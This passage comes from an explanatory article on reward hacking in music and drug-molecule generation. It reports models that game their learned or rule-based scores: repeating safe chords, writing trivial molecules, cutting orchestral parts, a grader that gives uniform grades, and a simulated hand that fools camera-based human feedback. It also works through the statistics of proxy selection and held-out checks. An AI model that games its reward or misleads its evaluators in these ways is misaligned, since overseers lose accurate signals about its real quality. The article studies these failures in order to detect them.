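| Notes that belong to a motif | 5.9% | 75.7% | 69.3% |

The sizes of the rewards help explain the results. Excessive repetition incurred a 100-point penalty each time and almost disappeared. A unique highest or lowest note added only 3 points at the end of a melody, and melodies with a single highest note became less common.

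People on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk compared pairs of melodies, giving 192 ratings. They preferred all three tuned versions to the original, and liked the G-learning version least of the three. The rules therefore improved the melodies for these listeners, although the test can't show which rules mattered.

Despite the near-zero figure for repetition, Jaques and colleagues describe the G-learning melodies as chaotic and say that they include sequences of repeated notes. The measure counts only excessive repetition, so it presumably missed shorter runs.

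The same team trained a network to write chemical formulas for possible drugs in SMILES, a format that represents a molecule as a line of text. The reward was higher for valid formulas and for several properties useful in a drug. The network learned to score well by writing the single letter N, or a long row of Cs, which stands for a chain of carbon atoms. The team added penalties for both. The share of valid formulas then rose from 30.3% to 35.8%, but an estimate of overall drug-likeness fell from 0.678 to 0.417 because the network still tended to write very simple molecules.

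Rule-based rewards also depend on whether a program can read the output. *Do Language Models Need Music Supervision?* (2026) describes rewards for tunes in ABC notation, a plain-text music format. If a model writes the default note length as *L:8* instead of *L:1/8*, the program can't parse the file and the tune scores zero. Users do need a valid file, but a good melody with one bad line gets the same score as a page of prose.

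### Learned scores for notation and piano music

Rules cover only the qualities someone has written down, so developers have more recently used neural networks to rate music. In *NotaGen*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write classical sheet music in ABC notation. They trained it first on 1.6 million pieces, then on 8,948 classical works labelled by period, composer and instruments.

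The team computed the reward with CLaMP 2, a network that turns a piece of music into a list of numbers describing its general character. They averaged these lists over the real pieces with a given label, then scored each generated piece by its similarity to that average. The model wrote about 100 pieces for each of 112 labels. The team put the top-scoring tenth in a "chosen" set and the bottom tenth in a "rejected" set, then trained the model to make the chosen pieces more likely relative to the rejected ones. They did this three times.

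The average similarity rose from 0.570 to 0.674, 0.708 and finally 0.730, compared with 0.792 for real pieces. A model that scored above 0.792 would be writing music closer to the average than real music usually is, which would be a reason to check its variety. The team had no automatic measure of variety.

The team also ran blind comparisons with 92 people from music colleges, who received videos of the scores with sound. NotaGen got more votes after tuning than before, but fewer than human compositions. Two other models also got more votes after tuning with the same method, but one of them, MuPT, got worse at basic notation. The share of its bars with misaligned durations rose from 0.8% to 4.7%, while its similarity score rose from 0.515 to 0.674. In NotaGen, this error became slightly rarer. The team suspects the cause is MuPT's text encoding, which can merge a note's pitch and duration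 into one unit, so that changing the probability of one also affects the other.

In *SMART*, Jonason, Casini and Sturm (2025) tuned a model that writes piano MIDI, but computed the reward from audio. They played each MIDI file through a sampled piano and passed ten seconds of the audio to Meta's Audiobox Aesthetics, a network trained to predict people's ratings of recordings. They used one of its four ratings, "content enjoyment".

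Fourteen people from a computer science department rated excerpts from the model before and after tuning. Their average rating on a scale of 1 to 10 rose by 1.22 points from about 4.1, with a 95% interval of 0.61 to 1.83. The tuned model wrote more notes, left fewer pauses and varied the loudness more, all of which could have made the excerpts more enjoyable.

The tuned model's outputs also often scored higher than recordings by pianists such as Keith Jarrett and Yuja Wang, which Jonason and colleagues attribute to the score's limits rather than the model's superiority. The score also depends on qualities of sound that a MIDI file doesn't contain. When they played the same ten pieces through five sets of piano sounds, average content enjoyment ranged from 5.35 to 6.60, a difference as large as the improvement in the listening test. *The ICASSP 2026 Automatic Song Aesthetics Evaluation Challenge*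 (2026) similarly describes Audiobox Aesthetics as favouring acoustic fidelity over higher-level musical qualities. Jonason's team kept the piano sound fixed during training so the model could not raise its score by changing instruments.

Stronger optimisation raised the scores further but made the model's outputs much more alike. The first training run had 200 rounds and a penalty for moving away from the original model. The team then increased the number of rounds to 1,000, and later also removed the penalty. Averaging 1,000 outputs revealed distinct patterns of notes because the same pitches kept appearing at the same times.

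### What selection does to a score

A simple calculation shows why a high score becomes less trustworthy after selection. Let a sample's score S be the sum of its target value T, which is what people want, and a gap G, which is everything else that affects the score:

S = T + G

Suppose that T and G are independent and that each has a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. S then has variance 2. The largest of 100 independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51, so the best of 100 scores averages 2.51 × √2 ≈ 3.55. For a sample with score s, the average target value is

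E[T | S = s] = s × Var(T) / [Var(T) + Var(G)] = s/2

The winner's target value and gap therefore both average 1.77. The gap averages 0 across random samples, so testing them would not reveal this overestimate.

Selection still raised the target from 0 to 1.77, though choosing directly by the target would have raised it to 2.51. If the gap's standard deviation were 2 instead of 1, the best score would average 5.61, but only 1.12 of that would come from the target.

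Under these assumptions, choosing from more samples always improves the target on average. This can change if the gap is occasionally extreme. Suppose one sample in 100 uses a trick like flipping the brick, with a gap of 10 and a target value of −1, for a score of 9. The other samples are as before.

| Samples to choose from | Target without the trick | Score with the trick | Target with the trick |
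|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 2.83 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 7.00 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 9.00 | −1.00 |

These are averages for the sample with the highest score. With ten samples, the trick usually doesn't occur and selection works well. With 1,000, it almost certainly occurs and is selected, so the result is worse than a random choice even though the score is at its highest.

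Training changes the system after each round, unlike picking once from a fixed set, so a trick that is rare at first can become common once the system earns a reward for it. The independence assumption can also fail in a way that helps, for example if good pieces tend to have small gaps. Nobody can check this from the score alone, because it records only the sum.

### Holding out a second score

Developers can keep a second score out of training and use it only to check progress. Suppose this score is T + H, where H is a gap with the same spread as G. If H is independent of G, the winner's second score averages 1.77, the same as its target value. If the two gaps have a correlation of ρ, the second score averages 1.77 + 1.77ρ. With ρ = 1, it averages 3.55, the same as the training score, so developers get no warning from it.

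Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Based Optimization for Text-to-Music Generation*, compared three scores on MusicGen-small, which generates audio from text descriptions. CLAP measures how well the audio fits the description, SongEval predicts musicians' ratings of songs, and Audiobox Aesthetics this time averages all four of its ratings. The team trained the model on one score at a time:

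| Score used in training | Change in CLAP | Change in SongEval | Change in Audiobox |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAP | +0.013 | +0.051 | −0.187 |
| SongEval | +0.005 | +0.195 | −0.345 |
| Audiobox | −0.019 | −0.053 | +0.584 |

The scores have different scales, so the sizes can only be compared within a column. Every run raised the score used in its training and lowered at least one of the others. The developers would have missed these drops if they had checked only the training score.

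The team also held out all three scores (CLAP, SongEval and Audiobox) and used a different reward, for which an audio-language model graded each clip on seven qualities using a written rubric. On MusicGen-small, all three held-out scores rose slightly with each of three graders. On a larger generator, ACE-Step, when one grader, Music Flamingo, gave all seven grades at once, its grades rose during training while all three held-out scores fell. It had been giving the same number for all seven qualities on more than 98% of clips.

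A single held-out score would not always be enough. When Qwen2-Audio was the grader instead, the SongEval and Audiobox scores improved more than in any other ACE-Step run, but the CLAP score fell by a quarter to a third. A developer who had held out only SongEval would have picked this model, even though its music matched the descriptions less well. Developers who use a held-out score to choose among many versions also start to favor versions that score well for reasons other than the quality they want to measure.

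### Limits on optimisation

A common limit is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the tuned model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the original. When Jaques and colleagues trained a network on the music rules alone, the original network gave the retrained network's notes an average log probability of −3.65. That corresponds to a probability of about 0.026, or one in 38, which is no better than choosing at random among the 38 possible symbols. The three versions they trained with a limit stayed closer to the songs in the training data.

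The limit can also preserve the original network's faults. The G-learning version multiplies what it has learned by that network's probabilities, which strongly favoured repeated notes. Jaques and colleagues think this is why the G-learning melodies still contained repeated notes.

A KL penalty does not always prevent a loss of variety. Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, trained systems to play chords along with a live melody. The reward favoured chords that fitted the melody, and the systems learned to repeat a few safe ones despite a KL penalty. A separate rule penalised playing the same chord more than four times in a row, but a system can avoid this penalty by alternating between two chords. One musician complained that an earlier system, ReaLchords, "just keeps giving me the same two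 chords".

The team added a second network that learned to tell generated chord sequences from real ones, and rewarded the system for sequences this network classified as real. The network kept learning during training, so a pattern it mistook for real early on might not keep earning the reward. In simulations, removing only this reward reduced variety, which is good evidence that the reward was responsible for the added variety. Twelve experienced musicians rated the new system above ReaLchords for speed of adaptation and for their own sense of control. Those ratings are weaker evidence for the reward's effect because the two systems also differed in their training data.

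Stopping training early is a simpler limit, but developers need a way to know when to stop. In one of the ACE-Step experiments by Wang, Yang and colleagues, the reward was a rubric grade for whether the music used the requested instruments. The score from a separate instrument detector peaked after 20 training updates and was below its starting value by update 30. The rubric grade kept rising, so developers could not have used it to decide when to stop.

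### Asking people to check

People can notice faults that no score measures. Anyone watching the robot arm could see that it had turned the brick over instead of picking it up. But people can miss faults too. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand that was supposed to learn to grasp an object, using feedback from people who watched it through a camera. The hand hovered between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be holding it. A view from another angle would probably have shown that it wasn't.

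Listening tests support several of the tuned music systems, but the tests are often small. Wang, Yang and colleagues asked seven people to compare their best ACE-Step model with the untuned one, and the listeners preferred the tuned model in 36 of 52 judgements (69%). A test that treats all 52 judgements as independent gives a p-value of 0.008. But when the analysis accounts for repeated listeners and descriptions, the 95% interval for the preference rate runs from 48% to 89%, which just includes an even split.

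What people notice also depends on how they listen. In the *SMART* study, each person heard 15 short excerpts from the tuned model. That is enough to judge how enjoyable the excerpts are, but may be too few to notice that a thousand outputs share the same patterns. The musicians in the live accompaniment study played with each system for several minutes and did notice the repeated chords. Both *SMART* and the ACE-Step study tested outputs for randomly chosen prompts. Developers should also listen to the highest-scoring outputs, because selection makes large gaps more common among them.

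### Rewards from another representation

A reward computed from sound can reflect qualities that are hard to read from note symbols, such as how harsh a chord sounds when an orchestra plays it. In *SymphonyGen*, He, Nan and colleagues (2026) trained a model that writes orchestral music as symbols. They synthesised each piece and rewarded the model for audio that resembled the average of five recordings of video game music, as measured by CLaMP 3, a successor to CLaMP 2 that can also process audio.

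A separate measure of dissonance fell by nearly half, and two measures of melodic activity held steady or rose slightly. But the number of instrumental parts playing at once also dropped substantially. Using fewer parts is an easy way to avoid clashes, but a composer who asks for an orchestra usually wants a fuller sound. Changing the representation had therefore replaced one gap with another, which the team found because they counted the parts separately. They later used a combined reward to counteract the loss of parts.

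When software can measure a quality fairly directly, a specialised measurement can work better as a reward than a general grade. Wang, Yang and colleagues trained ACE-Step to follow a requested tempo, using either a beat tracker or an audio-language model's rubric grade as the reward. The beat tracker doubled the tempo score, while the rubric achieved about a quarter of that gain. For musical key, a key detector raised accuracy from about 4% (chance for 24 keys) to 13%, while the rubric brought no improvement. However, the same beat tracker and key detector supplied both the reward and the final score in these runs, so some of the gain may come from music that suits their particular errors. Checking the tempo results with a second tracker or a musician tapping along could help show whether it does.
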